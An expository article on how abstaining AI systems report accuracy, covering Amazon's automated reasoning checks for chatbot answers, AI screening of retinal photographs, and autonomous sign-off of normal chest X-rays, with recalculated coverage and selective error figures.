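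*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), Amazon's technical paper on the service, gives an example where the solver is clearly useful. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly says that this is not enough. Admission with the ordinary senior discount costs $35.75 including tax, but the park also sells credits at 60 cents that count as a dollar each. Using 15 of them reduces the senior discount but still lowers the total to $35.34. The service found this combination and declined to certify the chatbot's answer, which two Claude models from 2025 accepted.

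The mathematical guarantee covers only the solver's step. If a language model mistranslates the policy or the answer, the solver can correctly prove the wrong statement. A "valid" result also reflects only the facts that the policy has variables for. AWS warns that the service might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether the note is fake.

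### What the 99% is a share of

An and colleagues report a measure they call soundness, which is most likely the source of the advertised figure:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

If an approval counts as an accepted case, this measure is one minus the overall error. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper that the measure exceeded 99%, and the later version gives the full counts. The researchers ran the service three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents, 377 of them valid, which produced 1,689 decisions. The service approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly.

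- Soundness is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%.
- Coverage is 179/1,689, or 10.6%.
- Selective error is 10/179, or 5.6%.
- The share of valid answers approved is 169/1,131, or 14.9%.

The service therefore failed to certify 962 of the 1,131 valid answers. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. The paper also reports this figure, and notes that soundness "rewards abstention" and needs a second measure beside it. The advertising used "accuracy" for what appears to be soundness.

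A program that approved 3% of the answers at random would reach 99% soundness on this test, although a third of its approvals would be wrong. The next table compares Amazon's service with some of the alternatives in the paper.

| Method | Approved | Wrongly approved | Soundness | Selective error | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service | 179 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
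| Same, with one translation instead of three | 344 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| LINC, an academic system that also uses logic | 76 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 671 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% | 55.0% |
| Approving nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined | 0% |

Amazon's service has only a slightly lower selective error than a language model asked to judge the answers directly, and the model approved more than three times as many valid answers. The two methods were not compared at the same coverage, so these figures don't show which ranks answers better. The language model approved 453 more valid answers and 39 more wrong ones, so Amazon's service is the better choice only if approving one wrong answer does more harm than refusing about 12 valid ones. That could easily be true for a lender whose chatbot might promise a customer an interest-free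 loan.

An and colleagues defend soundness on the ground that their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any request is to end in a wrong approval. That is sensible for the operator, but a person who has received an approved answer needs the selective error, which depends heavily on how often the chatbot gives invalid answers. In the test, a third of the answers were invalid and 5.6% of the service's approvals were wrong. If a better chatbot gave only 5% invalid answers and the service caught them at the same rate, about 0.6% of its approvals would be wrong.

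The test may not predict that rate well. The researchers made most of the invalid answers by removing conditions from correct answers or contradicting them, and they acknowledge that real chatbot errors may look different. Running each answer three times also adds less information than testing new answers, since the 179 approvals could have come from as few as 61 different answers.

### What happens to the answers it does not approve

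According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service returns its findings without blocking anything, and the customer's own software then shows the answer, rewrites it or asks the user for more information. AWS charges for each check whatever the result. An and colleagues argue that low coverage means "more deferrals, not more failures", because a chatbot can revise its answer or pass the case to a support agent. They do not measure how often those agents make mistakes, so the error rate of the whole process is unknown.

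In their test of revision, on policies from six businesses, the share of approved answers rose from 9% to 46% after a language model had revised the rejected ones up to three times. But each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to be approved, and the 99.4% applies to a single check. The best evidence on this risk comes from a very small sample of 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable. After up to ten revisions, the service did clearly better than the other methods in that comparison, approving an answer to one question while they approved answers to between 9 and 14.

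Having people correct the rules also helps. In a test with Ryanair's refund policy, the uncorrected rules led to 13 approvals, two wrong, and soundness was 96.8%, below the advertised level. After several hours of corrections, the service approved 20 of the 44 valid answers and made no wrong approvals. Twenty approvals without an error are consistent with a true selective error of up to 14%. The people correcting the rules had already used some of the test cases, so only about a third were new.

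### What a buyer needed to know

The most important disclosure missing for the legal tools was the definition of a hallucination. LexisNexis could have stated that its links lead to real documents but that these might not support the answer. Thomson Reuters would have had to publish the test questions, the grading rules and the number of refusals to support its 90% figure. Buyers could not easily get this information by testing the tools, since both companies restricted access and LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated queries.

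Amazon published the necessary figures in a technical paper rather than beside the claim. One sentence in the advertisement would have been enough: "In our test, the service approved 15% of valid answers, and 5.6% of its approvals were wrong." Amazon has not released its modified test data, but any customer can try the service on its own policy. To show that fewer than 1% of approvals are wrong, the customer would need 299 approvals without an error, which would take about 2,800 different answers at the coverage in Amazon's test.

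## Eye screening: photographs that software does not grade

When a program does not grade a photograph of a patient's eye, the patient may still have the disease, so someone has to examine the eye. Amazon's service differs because a chatbot can write another answer if the service does not approve the first.

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness. Treatment works best early, but symptoms often don't appear until the damage is advanced, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. Fewer than half keep to the recommended schedule. To reach more patients, a clinic can photograph the retina during an ordinary diabetes appointment and have software check the image for signs of damage.

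Some photographs are too poor to use because the pupil is small, the room is too bright or a cataract has clouded the lens. The program may then defer the case by reporting that the image is "ungradable" or of "insufficient quality".

Studies of medical tests usually report two rates, which keep missed disease apart from false alarms:

- Sensitivity = patients with the disease whom the test identifies / all patients with the disease
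- Specificity = patients without the disease whom the test clears / all patients without the disease

In practice, "all patients" often means all patients with a gradable photograph.

### The 2018 trial of IDx-DR

IDx-DR was the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. At ten primary care sites, existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. The program checked for more than mild disease, the level at which guidelines recommend a specialist's assessment. For comparison, expert photographers took wider, stereoscopic images, and a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them.

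The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy, and 892 completed it. Of these, 40 lacked a complete grading from the reading centre. The program declined to grade 33 of the other 852, which left 819 in the main analysis.

| IDx-DR's result | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Insufficient image quality | 10 | 23 | 33 |
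| Total | 208 | 644 | 852 |

Coverage was 96.1%. The published sensitivity (87.2%) and specificity (90.7%) come from a statistical model, used partly because the trial had recruited extra people who were likely to have the disease. The raw counts give 87.4% and 89.5%. Of the 581 people the program cleared, 25 (4.3%) had the disease.

All these accuracy figures leave out the 33 refusals. The next table adds them back in different ways.

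| How the 33 refusals count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% (173/198) | 89.5% (556/621) |
| As referrals to an eye doctor | 88.0% (183/208) | 86.3% (556/644) |
| As "no disease" | 83.2% (173/208) | 89.9% (579/644) |
| As errors in every case | 83.2% (173/208) | 86.3% (556/644) |

The right row depends on what the clinic does with people whose photographs the program cannot grade. If it refers them all, sensitivity hardly changes, but 23 people without retinopathy make an extra trip. If it sends them home, ten more people with the disease go untreated, and sensitivity falls below the trial's 85% goal. Abràmoff and colleagues include a worst-case calculation, but it covers the 40 people without a reference grading, not the 33 with ungradable photographs.

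Even the referral row is optimistic, because it counts every case as found by the eye doctor. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, by the same standard, when they examined the retina directly. At those rates, they would find three to seven of the ten cases, and the whole process would have a sensitivity of 85% to 87%.

Reaching 96.1% coverage also took retries and eye drops. Only 64.7% of participants completed the photography at the first attempt. The rest needed up to five retries, and 23.6% of all participants needed drops to widen their pupils. A busy clinic that took only one set of photographs would have coverage closer to 65% with the same software.

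The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what such programs can do. Newer systems have had their own trials. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested one of them, AEYE-DS, on more than 1,200 patients in three studies, reported in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. But the question of how to count refusals is the same for all these systems.

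### Keeping inconclusive results in the table

Most studies of medical tests use a 2×2 table, with rows for positive and negative results and columns for patients with and without the disease. This leaves no place for patients with inconclusive results, so the usual remedy is to add a third row for them, as in the 3×2 table above for IDx-DR.

A reader still has to turn the three rows into a sensitivity and a specificity. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a cautious rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts an inconclusive result as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if the patient does not. The last row of the table of refusals follows this rule.

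The rule can make a large difference. Schütz's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, applied it to scans of the heart's arteries. The thesis is based on a 2012 paper with Schlattmann and Dewey in the medical journal BMJ. Only 26 of 120 eligible studies gave enough detail to build both kinds of table. Across those 26, with 2,298 patients, sensitivity was 98.2% without the inconclusive scans and 92.7% with them. The change matters most to a patient with a clear scan. A negative result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.02 in the 2×2 analysis and by 0.09 in the 3×2 analysis, so someone whose chance of disease was 50% before the scan has a remaining chance of about 2% or about 8%, respectively.

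Intention to diagnose can be criticised for counting an unreadable image as "no disease" when the patient is ill and as "disease" when the patient is well. A real clinic has to treat all unreadable images alike, because it doesn't yet know who is ill. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed the same 26 studies, treating unreadable scans as missing data, and got figures close to those from leaving them out. These figures are a fair estimate of how accurate the scans would be if all were readable, provided that unreadable scans are not especially hard cases. They are less useful to a hospital that has to do something about the unreadable ones.

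Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, take a middle position. They distinguish a failed test, such as a blurred photograph, from a valid test with an unclear result. They would include unclear results in the table and report failed tests separately, along with their causes and any link to the disease. They say the analysis should then follow what doctors would do with each patient.

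In one example, 15% of results from a scan for bladder cancer were unclear. Without those results, the scan had a specificity of 100%, and 99% of its positive results were correct. But because missing a cancer is so serious, patients with an unclear scan would need a further examination, just as they would after a positive one. Counting unclear results as positive reduces the specificity to 83% and the share of positive results that are correct to 58%.

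For eye screening, the main analysis seems better if it treats ungradable photographs as the clinic does, with an intention-to-diagnose analysis beside it as a lower limit. Whether the table includes these photographs matters little if the study reports how many of those patients had the disease.

Studies of AI screening for diabetic retinopathy do not agree on how to count ungradable images. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* (Uy, Fielding and colleagues, 2023) pooled 15 studies and excluded ungradable images, on the ground that including them could distort the assessment of the AI. Its pooled patient-level sensitivity of 95.3% therefore applies only to people with usable photographs. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* (Cleland, Rwiza and colleagues, 2023) reviewed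 some studies that counted an ungradable image, as well as actual disease, as a reason for referral, and others that did not. Two programs with the same published sensitivity may therefore have been tested on different tasks.

### A new version that refused more patients

How a study counts refusals can decide which of two versions of a program looks better. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022) reproduces the summary the manufacturer submitted to the FDA for an update of IDx-DR. The main change was a new component for judging image quality. The manufacturer ran the old and new versions on photographs of 850 people from the 2018 trial.

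| | Old version (2.0) | New version (2.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients refused | 31 | 41 |
| Sensitivity, refusals left out | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Specificity, refusals left out | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Sensitivity, refusals counted as errors | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Specificity, refusals counted as errors | 85.9% | 85.5% |

The new version does better on both measures if refusals are left out and worse on both if they count as errors. The differences involve very few patients. The new version graded ten fewer people and made five fewer errors (one fewer missed case and four fewer false alarms), but it also gave five fewer right answers. By Chow's rule, that is a good trade if a refusal does less than half as much harm as an error, which seems likely where patients can easily see an eye doctor. The new version also accepted slightly more patients on their first photographs, 64.9% against 62.7%, so it may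 have saved some patients a retake.

The submission and the 2018 paper differ on how many of the refused patients had the disease. The count is ten of 33 in the paper and five of 31 in the submission, which covers the old version. As a result, the sensitivity with refusals counted as errors is 85.2% here, above the trial's 85% goal, and 83.2% in the earlier table, below it.

### What the reporting rules require

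Under STARD, the main checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should report how they handled indeterminate results. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews of how well studies had followed STARD and found that only 35% of 1,156 studies met this requirement, although the reviews may have differed in how they judged it.

Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) explain the current version in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*. It calls for a table of the test's results against those of the reference standard, as *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* notes. Adding a row for ungradable images makes this a 3×2 table, from which any reader could recalculate the accuracy in the ways shown above. STARD-AI, an extension for AI systems, adds items on where the data came from, how researchers prepared it and whether the system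 is fair, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. The item on preparation matters here because if a researcher deletes poor photographs before the test begins, the program never has to refuse them and its coverage will look perfect.

The FDA's rules for retinal software, which Innolitics also reproduces, require the manufacturer to test sensitivity and specificity "across the range of available device outcomes". The label must summarise performance for each output, with confidence intervals. "Insufficient image quality" is one of IDx-DR's three outputs, so the label presumably has to include it. The rules also require a training programme for taking good photographs. They set no minimum coverage and don't specify whether a refusal counts as a referral, a miss or neither.

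A British standard cited by Uy and colleagues requires a sensitivity of at least 80%, a specificity of at least 95% and a technical failure rate of no more than 5%. The limit on failures stops a developer from reaching the accuracy targets by refusing every difficult eye. Both versions of IDx-DR would meet the failure limit, the new one only just, at 4.8%, but neither would meet the specificity target.

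### Software that refused nothing

A program can also decline too few photographs. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) tested RetinaLyze at ten Danish general practices in 2022 and 2023. RetinaLyze, on sale since 2013, is an older type of software that counts red spots on the retina and ignores other signs of disease. It can return a grey result, which means the image quality is insufficient. After the screening, patients had a full examination at an eye clinic, where two specialists graded new photographs.

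The program never returned a grey result. Two people experienced in judging image quality checked the same photographs and classed 68 of them, or 18.6%, as ungradable. The main analysis included 62 of these.

| Photographs | Number | Diseased eyes found | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 336 | 14 of 19 (73.7%) | 31 | 36 (10.7%) |
| Judged gradable | 274 | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | 29 | 32 (11.7%) |
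| Judged ungradable | 62 | 2 of 4 | 2 | 4 (6.5%) |

Removing the poor photographs raised the sensitivity from 73.7% to 80.0%, but it excluded only four diseased eyes. The 95% intervals, 51% to 88% and 52% to 96%, mostly overlap. If the program had missed one more of the 15 remaining diseased eyes, its sensitivity would have been 73.3%, slightly lower than before the removal.

The last row, calculated from the published counts, shows that the program made fewer errors per photograph on the ungradable images than on the good ones. It found signs of disease in only four of the 62 ungradable images, and was usually right because 58 of those eyes were healthy. An operator who watched only the overall error rate would conclude that the poor photographs were no problem, even though the program missed the disease in two of the four diseased eyes.

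The 18.6% also depends on counting a photograph as ungradable if the two checkers disagreed about it. They agreed on 89.2% of photographs, which implies that both rejected only about 28, or 8%. Even so, a program that accepts all 28 has no useful quality check.

Staff at the practices were supposed to check the photographs too, but they had heard that the software would detect poor ones, and a few left it to the software. The camera showed each picture for two seconds, and Krogh and colleagues suspect that some staff never reopened the pictures for a closer look. An advertised ability to abstain can therefore do harm if it doesn't work, because people stop checking for themselves.

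### Whose photographs are ungradable

Ungradable photographs are more common among some patients than others. In the 2018 trial, 48% of the 73 people missing from the main analysis had a cloudy lens, or a lens that nobody could assess, compared with 10% of the people in it. The missing people were also more likely to be 65 or older (48% against 31%) and to be Black (47% against 28%). The paper reports no significant difference by race, but a direct comparison of Black participants with everyone else gives a p-value of about 0.001. The 73 include 40 people without a reference grading as well as the 33 the program refused, so these figures don't show whom the program itself refused.

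*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a program installed at a community health centre in Punjab, India. Human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of the 50 had a cataract. The program rejected only four of these 50 eyes and gave results for the other 46, including all 21 with a cataract.

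(The study's headline sensitivity of 99.6% for any retinopathy cannot be right. The program reported disease in 124 eyes and the graders in 189, so it found at most 66% of the cases. The study appears to have swapped sensitivity with specificity, which it gives as 64.7%.)

*Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in Dominica of a program that grades every image. The program normally prompts for a retake if the quality is low, but the researchers ran it only afterwards, to keep its results from influencing the human grader. The grader could not grade either eye of 52 of the 587 patients and counted all 52 as needing referral. The program also classed 32 of them as needing referral, but reported no signs of disease for the other 20. Its sensitivity was 77.5% (207 of 267) with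 these 52 patients included and 81.4% (175 of 215) without them.

Kemp and colleagues think the higher figure better reflects the program's ability, because in the field it would have prompted for better photographs. That is reasonable for patients whose first photograph was merely blurred, but prompting wouldn't help someone whose cataract would spoil every retake.

A confidence threshold can affect groups unequally even when every photograph is of good quality. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested this on five collections of images and texts. As the systems abstained more, average accuracy rose, but the gaps between groups often widened, and for some groups accuracy on the accepted cases fell. The systems had learned shortcuts that worked for most people but produced confident errors for the rest. When the researchers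 trained systems to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstaining helped all the groups.

Suppose a program screens 900 people with clear lenses and gets 90 wrong, and 100 people with cloudy lenses and gets 40 wrong. With a threshold for declining cases, it accepts 800 of the first group with 40 errors, and 40 of the second group with 20 errors. Its overall selective error falls from 13% to 7.1%, but for people with cloudy lenses it rises from 40% to 50%, and the program declines 60% of their cases. This can happen if a cloudy photograph hides the signs of disease and the program treats their absence as strong evidence of health. Readers can detect the problem only if the report gives coverage and selective error for each group.

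*Not Just How Much, But Where*, a newer experiment, found a similar problem between grades of disease. It used 39,970 eye photographs from three public collections and measured the share of accepted serious cases that the program graded as safe. Deferring the cases where the program was most uncertain about the serious grades, instead of those where it was most uncertain overall, reduced this share by 34.7% across coverage levels. The choice of confidence score therefore affects which patients are misgraded, even at the same coverage.

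### After an ungradable photograph

The first step is usually to take another photograph, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. If that fails, an eye specialist needs to examine the patient. Kemp and colleagues point out that a cataract or corneal problem may have caused the poor photograph, so the visit can be worthwhile even for someone without retinopathy. Cleland and colleagues report that nurses in Thailand who used a Google system generally liked it but had concerns about the images it classed as ungradable.

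Little is known about how many of these patients see a specialist, and the evidence from other referrals is mixed. In the Danish study, the eye clinic phoned all 220 patients who had been to the general practices, offered them several dates and refunded their travel. Even so, 37 (17%) never had the second examination.

The Indian study followed 64 patients whom the program had referred because of disease. The researchers reached 28 of them by phone, and nine of those had gone. Duggal and colleagues report attendance as 14%, which counts all 64 patients. Among the 28 who answered, it was 32%, and whether the other 36 went is unknown. Five of the nine went to places that had no eye care. Of the 19 who gave a reason for not going, 11 said it was harvest season.

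If only 14% of referred patients saw a specialist, it would hardly matter how IDx-DR's ungraded patients were counted. Of the 208 people with the disease in its trial, the program detected 173 and could not grade the photographs of ten. If all 183 had been referred and 14% had gone, about 26 would have seen a specialist. At that attendance rate, the effect of leaving a patient ungraded is much closer to that of missing a case than to that of making a referral.

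Better photographs reduce the number of patients who face this problem. At the Punjab health centre, bad lighting and an unreliable power supply had made 26% of images ungradable. After the team set up a dark room, adjusted the seating and reinforced the equipment, the figure fell to 4.4%.

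## Chest X-rays reported as normal without a radiologist

ChestLink, a program for chest X-rays, writes a final report only if it is highly confident that an image is normal, and leaves every other image to a radiologist. It declines most of the images it receives, including those of perfect quality, whereas IDx-DR grades nearly every patient and declines only poor photographs. *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, by Oxipit, the Lithuanian company that developed ChestLink, gives two reasons for this design: radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities, and they know the patient's history, while the program has only the image.

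ChestLink can only sign off images as normal, so its only possible error is to sign off an abnormal one. Its coverage is the share of all images it signs off, and its specificity is the share of normal images it signs off. Its sensitivity is the share of abnormal images it does not sign off. These count as detected even though the program has not diagnosed them, so a program that signed off nothing would have a sensitivity of 100%.

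### The claim of zero clinically relevant errors

In 2022, ChestLink received a CE mark, which a medical device needs before it can be sold in the European Union. Oxipit's chief executive, Gediminas Peksys, said in the company's announcement, *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, that a sensitivity of 99% had meant "zero clinically relevant errors" at the pilot hospitals. ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 images there in over a year, with people checking its reports.

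The announcement doesn't give the share of the 500,000 images that ChestLink reported on its own, and the zero errors apply only to that share. In its explanation of the design, Oxipit says ChestLink can automate up to 30% of the daily workload, while FDAnews' *Oxipit Obtains CE Mark for Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application* (2022) reported up to 40%. At 30%, ChestLink would have signed off about 150,000 images. By the rule of three, the error rate would then be below 1 in 50,000, but only if the people checking the reports caught every relevant mistake.

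The claim also depends on the words "clinically relevant", which the announcement does not define. Oxipit says up to 80% of chest X-rays in primary care may be normal. If 80% of the pilot images were normal, 100,000 were abnormal, and at 99% sensitivity ChestLink would have reported about 1,000 of those as normal. The claim is true only if none of them showed a clinically relevant abnormality.

Oxipit (2022) later promoted a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care images in which ChestLink signed off 36.4% of the normal images and missed no critical findings. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, report that 46% to 48% of the images in that study were normal, so ChestLink signed off about 17% of all images. They also criticise the study because experts reviewed only the images on which the program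 and the original report disagreed. If the program and the radiologist had both missed a tumour, the image would have counted as a correct "normal".

### Ten misses among 130 images

A Danish study avoided this problem by having chest radiologists label every image without seeing the program's results. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on 1,529 patients who had chest X-rays at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region in January 2020. The trade news site AuntMinnie identified the program as ChestLink.

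| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed off as normal | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Left to a radiologist | 1,090 | 309 | 1,399 |
| Total | 1,100 | 429 | 1,529 |

The program's sensitivity was 99.1% (1,090 of 1,100 abnormal images) and its specificity was 28.0% (120 of 429 normal images). Plesner and colleagues also report that the program could handle 7.8% of all images by itself, but this counts only the 120 correct reports. The program would also have reported ten abnormal images as normal, so its coverage was 130 of 1,529 images, or 8.5%.

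Of the 130 images the system signed off, ten were abnormal. That is 7.7%, or one in 13, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 14%. A reader who saw only the 99.1% figure might expect about one in a hundred.

Nine of the ten misses were findings that the experts had classed as unremarkable, such as an extra rib in the neck or slight wear in the spine, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. The tenth was a critical finding, a very subtle pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and shortness of breath. A CT scan five hours later showed it clearly. Plesner said in the release that the team could not find one image where the program had made a major mistake.

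If only the pneumonia counts as an error, the selective error falls from 7.7% to 0.8% (one case in 130), with a 95% interval reaching 4.2%. The study gives good reason to think that serious misses are uncommon, but it is far too small to show that they are as rare as 1 in 1,000.

### Comparing the program with radiologists

In the original hospital reports, radiologists had identified 72.3% of the abnormal images (779 of 1,078) and 93.5% of the critical ones (558 of 597). These figures exclude 22 reports that contained too little information. Plesner concluded that the program was more sensitive than the radiologists. The comparison favors the program because the radiologists had to decide every case, whereas the program was counted as detecting 1,090 abnormal images that it only passed to a radiologist, along with 309 normal ones. Some of the radiologists' 299 misses may also have been minor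 findings that they saw but did not think worth reporting.

The error rate of the whole process is more informative. With ChestLink in use, radiologists would still have read the other 1,399 images, presumably with about the same mistakes as before. The only new misses would be abnormal images that ChestLink signed off and a radiologist would have caught. RSNA's examples from the study show that the hospital reports had also called at least five of the ten abnormal images ChestLink signed off normal, including the one with pneumonia. ChestLink would therefore have added at most five missed abnormalities to the radiologists' 299, none of them critical, and saved 130 readings. This seems a better argument for the program than its sensitivity, although the program would have saved little work in these hospitals.

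### Why the figures depend on how common disease is

The Danish hospitals had many sick patients, and 72% of the images were abnormal. Even if the program kept the same sensitivity and specificity elsewhere, its coverage and selective error would change with the share of abnormal images.

| Abnormal images | Normal images signed off, per 1,000 | Abnormal images signed off, per 1,000 | Coverage | Selective error |
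|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% (the Danish hospitals) | 78 | 6.5 | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 140 | 4.5 | 14.4% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 224 | 1.8 | 22.6% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 266 | 0.5 | 26.6% | 0.2% |

At a clinic where one image in five is abnormal, the same program would sign off almost three times as large a share of images, and its error rate on those images would be about a tenth as high. The study showed some of this effect. According to RSNA, the program could sign off 11.6% of outpatient images, compared with 7.8% overall. The calculation is only a guide, because disease found at a routine check-up may be at an earlier stage and harder to see than disease in a hospital patient, which would lower the program's sensitivity.

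This program would sign off only 28% of images even if every patient were healthy. Yet a recent review gives 28% as the share of images the program sorted automatically in Denmark.

### 28% of which images?

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of programs that sort chest X-rays. Its table has a column for the number and percentage of images "autonomously sorted". In most rows, the percentage is the images signed off, rightly or wrongly, divided by all images. In the row for Plesner and colleagues, it is 120 divided by the 429 normal images, or 28%. Calculated as in most rows, it would be 8.5%.

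The review's counts also give the selective error for other studies. Dyer and colleagues tested a program on British hospital patients, AlJasmi and colleagues on people having medical checks for visas in the United Arab Emirates, and Subramanian and colleagues on images from India's healthcare system.

| Study | Abnormal images | Coverage | Misses among signed-off images | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
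| Plesner | 72% | 8.5% | 10 of 130 | 7.7% |
| Dyer | 85% | 15.0% | 13 of 583 | 2.2% |
| AlJasmi | 1.5% | 71.5% | 749 of 936,252 | 0.08% |
| Subramanian | 0.3% | 99.8% | 1,011 of 1,010,825 | 0.10% |

The column of abnormal images also gives the error rate of a program that signs off every image as normal. The Indian system had a selective error of 0.10%, but signing off every image unseen would have produced an error rate of only 0.30%. The system missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal images, or one in three. Dyer's program missed only 13 of 3,307, so it is far better at recognising disease, even though its selective error is more than 20 times as high. A normal result from the Indian system is still more reliable, because the people it screened were so unlikely to be ill in the first place.

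Vasilev and colleagues had to reconstruct most of these counts from published rates, and they got at least one wrong. For the Dutch study by Schalekamp and colleagues, they list 53% of images as signed off, with 18 misses. At a strict threshold, a program made by Lunit actually signed off 314 of the 1,670 images analysed (18.8% coverage), and 60 of the 314 were abnormal. The 53% is again a share of the normal images (254 of 479). The 15% workload reduction in the study's abstract is lower than 18.8% because its denominator also includes X-rays excluded from the test, such as those of children and those taken at the bedside.

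The review gives 42.3% as the "weighted average" share of images sorted automatically, but this is the plain average of the 12 percentages in the table (one study contributes two). Correcting the Danish and Dutch rows lowers it to about 38%. Weighting by number of images, using the table's counts, would give 77%. None of these averages would help a hospital much, because coverage depends strongly on which patients the hospital sees.

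### What a looser threshold costs

Schalekamp and colleagues also tested Lunit's default threshold, which the company chose for finding disease rather than for signing off normal images.

| | Strict threshold | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Images signed off | 314 (18.8%) | 753 (45.1%) |
| Normal | 254 | 442 |
| Clinically irrelevant findings | 45 | 202 |
| Clinically relevant findings | 11 | 81 |
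| Urgent findings | 4 | 28 |
| Critical findings | 0 | 0 |

The default threshold saves 439 more readings than the strict threshold, but 251 of those additional images are abnormal, including 24 with urgent findings. The program missed one urgent finding for every 79 images it signed off at the strict threshold, compared with one for every 18 of the additional images.

When the program declines an image, a radiologist reads it, as would have happened anyway. The looser threshold is therefore worthwhile only if avoiding 18 readings matters more than catching one urgent finding, which seems hard to defend when each image takes so little time to read. Even at the strict threshold, the program missed a mass near the root of the lung that a CT scan confirmed. The program looks for ten abnormalities, and Schalekamp and colleagues suggest that it missed the mass because it checks for widening only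 higher in the chest.

### The Moscow study and its missing false alarms

In the largest test outside the laboratory, held in Moscow between May and September 2024, three programs sorted 575,549 chest images from preventive check-ups and classed 54.8% as normal. The review's table lists 290 misses, no false alarms and a specificity of 100% for this study. The reviewers, who include several people who ran the study, rate its risk of bias as low and treat its 54.8% as the benchmark for what to expect in practice.

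The table lists 260,058 true positives for Moscow, which is exactly the number of images that the programs left to doctors, so the review counts every one of those images as abnormal. The wording of the original results encourages this. Vasilev's *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* reports "fully correct" sorting in 99.95% of cases and clinically significant discrepancies in 0.05%. These add up to 100%, so there is no separate category for healthy people whose images went to a doctor unnecessarily. The 0.05% is 290 divided by all 575,549 images, so the 99.95% includes the images left to doctors as correct.

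It is very unlikely that all 260,058 images left to doctors were abnormal, even though "not normal" included age-related changes and traces of old operations. If they all were, 45% of people at a routine check-up would have had an abnormal image, whereas the review puts the usual figure at 1% to 20%. In the same team's follow-up, *Целесообразность двойного автоматизированного просмотра результатов рентгенологических исследований*, Бажин, Васильев and colleagues (2026) state that they set the programs to a sensitivity of 1.0 and considered specificity unimportant. The review also cites an earlier experiment by members of the team in which a program with 100% sensitivity had a specificity of 77.4%. At that specificity, about 92,000 of the images left to doctors would have been normal.

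The 99.95% is the same kind of figure as the "soundness" that Amazon advertised as accuracy. For a person whose X-ray the system reported as normal, the chance of a clinically significant miss was 290 in 315,491, or 0.09% (about 1 in 1,090). This is low, but nearly twice the published error rate. The chance rises to 0.13% if we include 121 misses that the team considered insignificant, such as healed fractures.

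The way the programs were set shows why claims of perfect performance need caution. Their sensitivity at that stage was reported as 1.0, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.0. A bootstrap also gives a zero-width interval when the data contain no errors. The same programs then missed 411 abnormal images.

### What the Moscow programs missed

These misses were more serious than the Danish ones. In *Анализ ошибок автоматической сортировки профилактических исследований грудной клетки* (Бажин, Васильев and Владзимирский, 2025), two experienced radiologists re-examined all 411 cases along with the patients' records. Of the 290 significant misses, 188 were infiltrates (shadows that can indicate pneumonia or tuberculosis) and 78 were spots that can indicate a tumour, 12 of them more than a centimetre across. One program marked the image of a 28-year-old as normal, although the patient had a fever and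 a productive cough and the image showed a shadow 10 centimetres wide.

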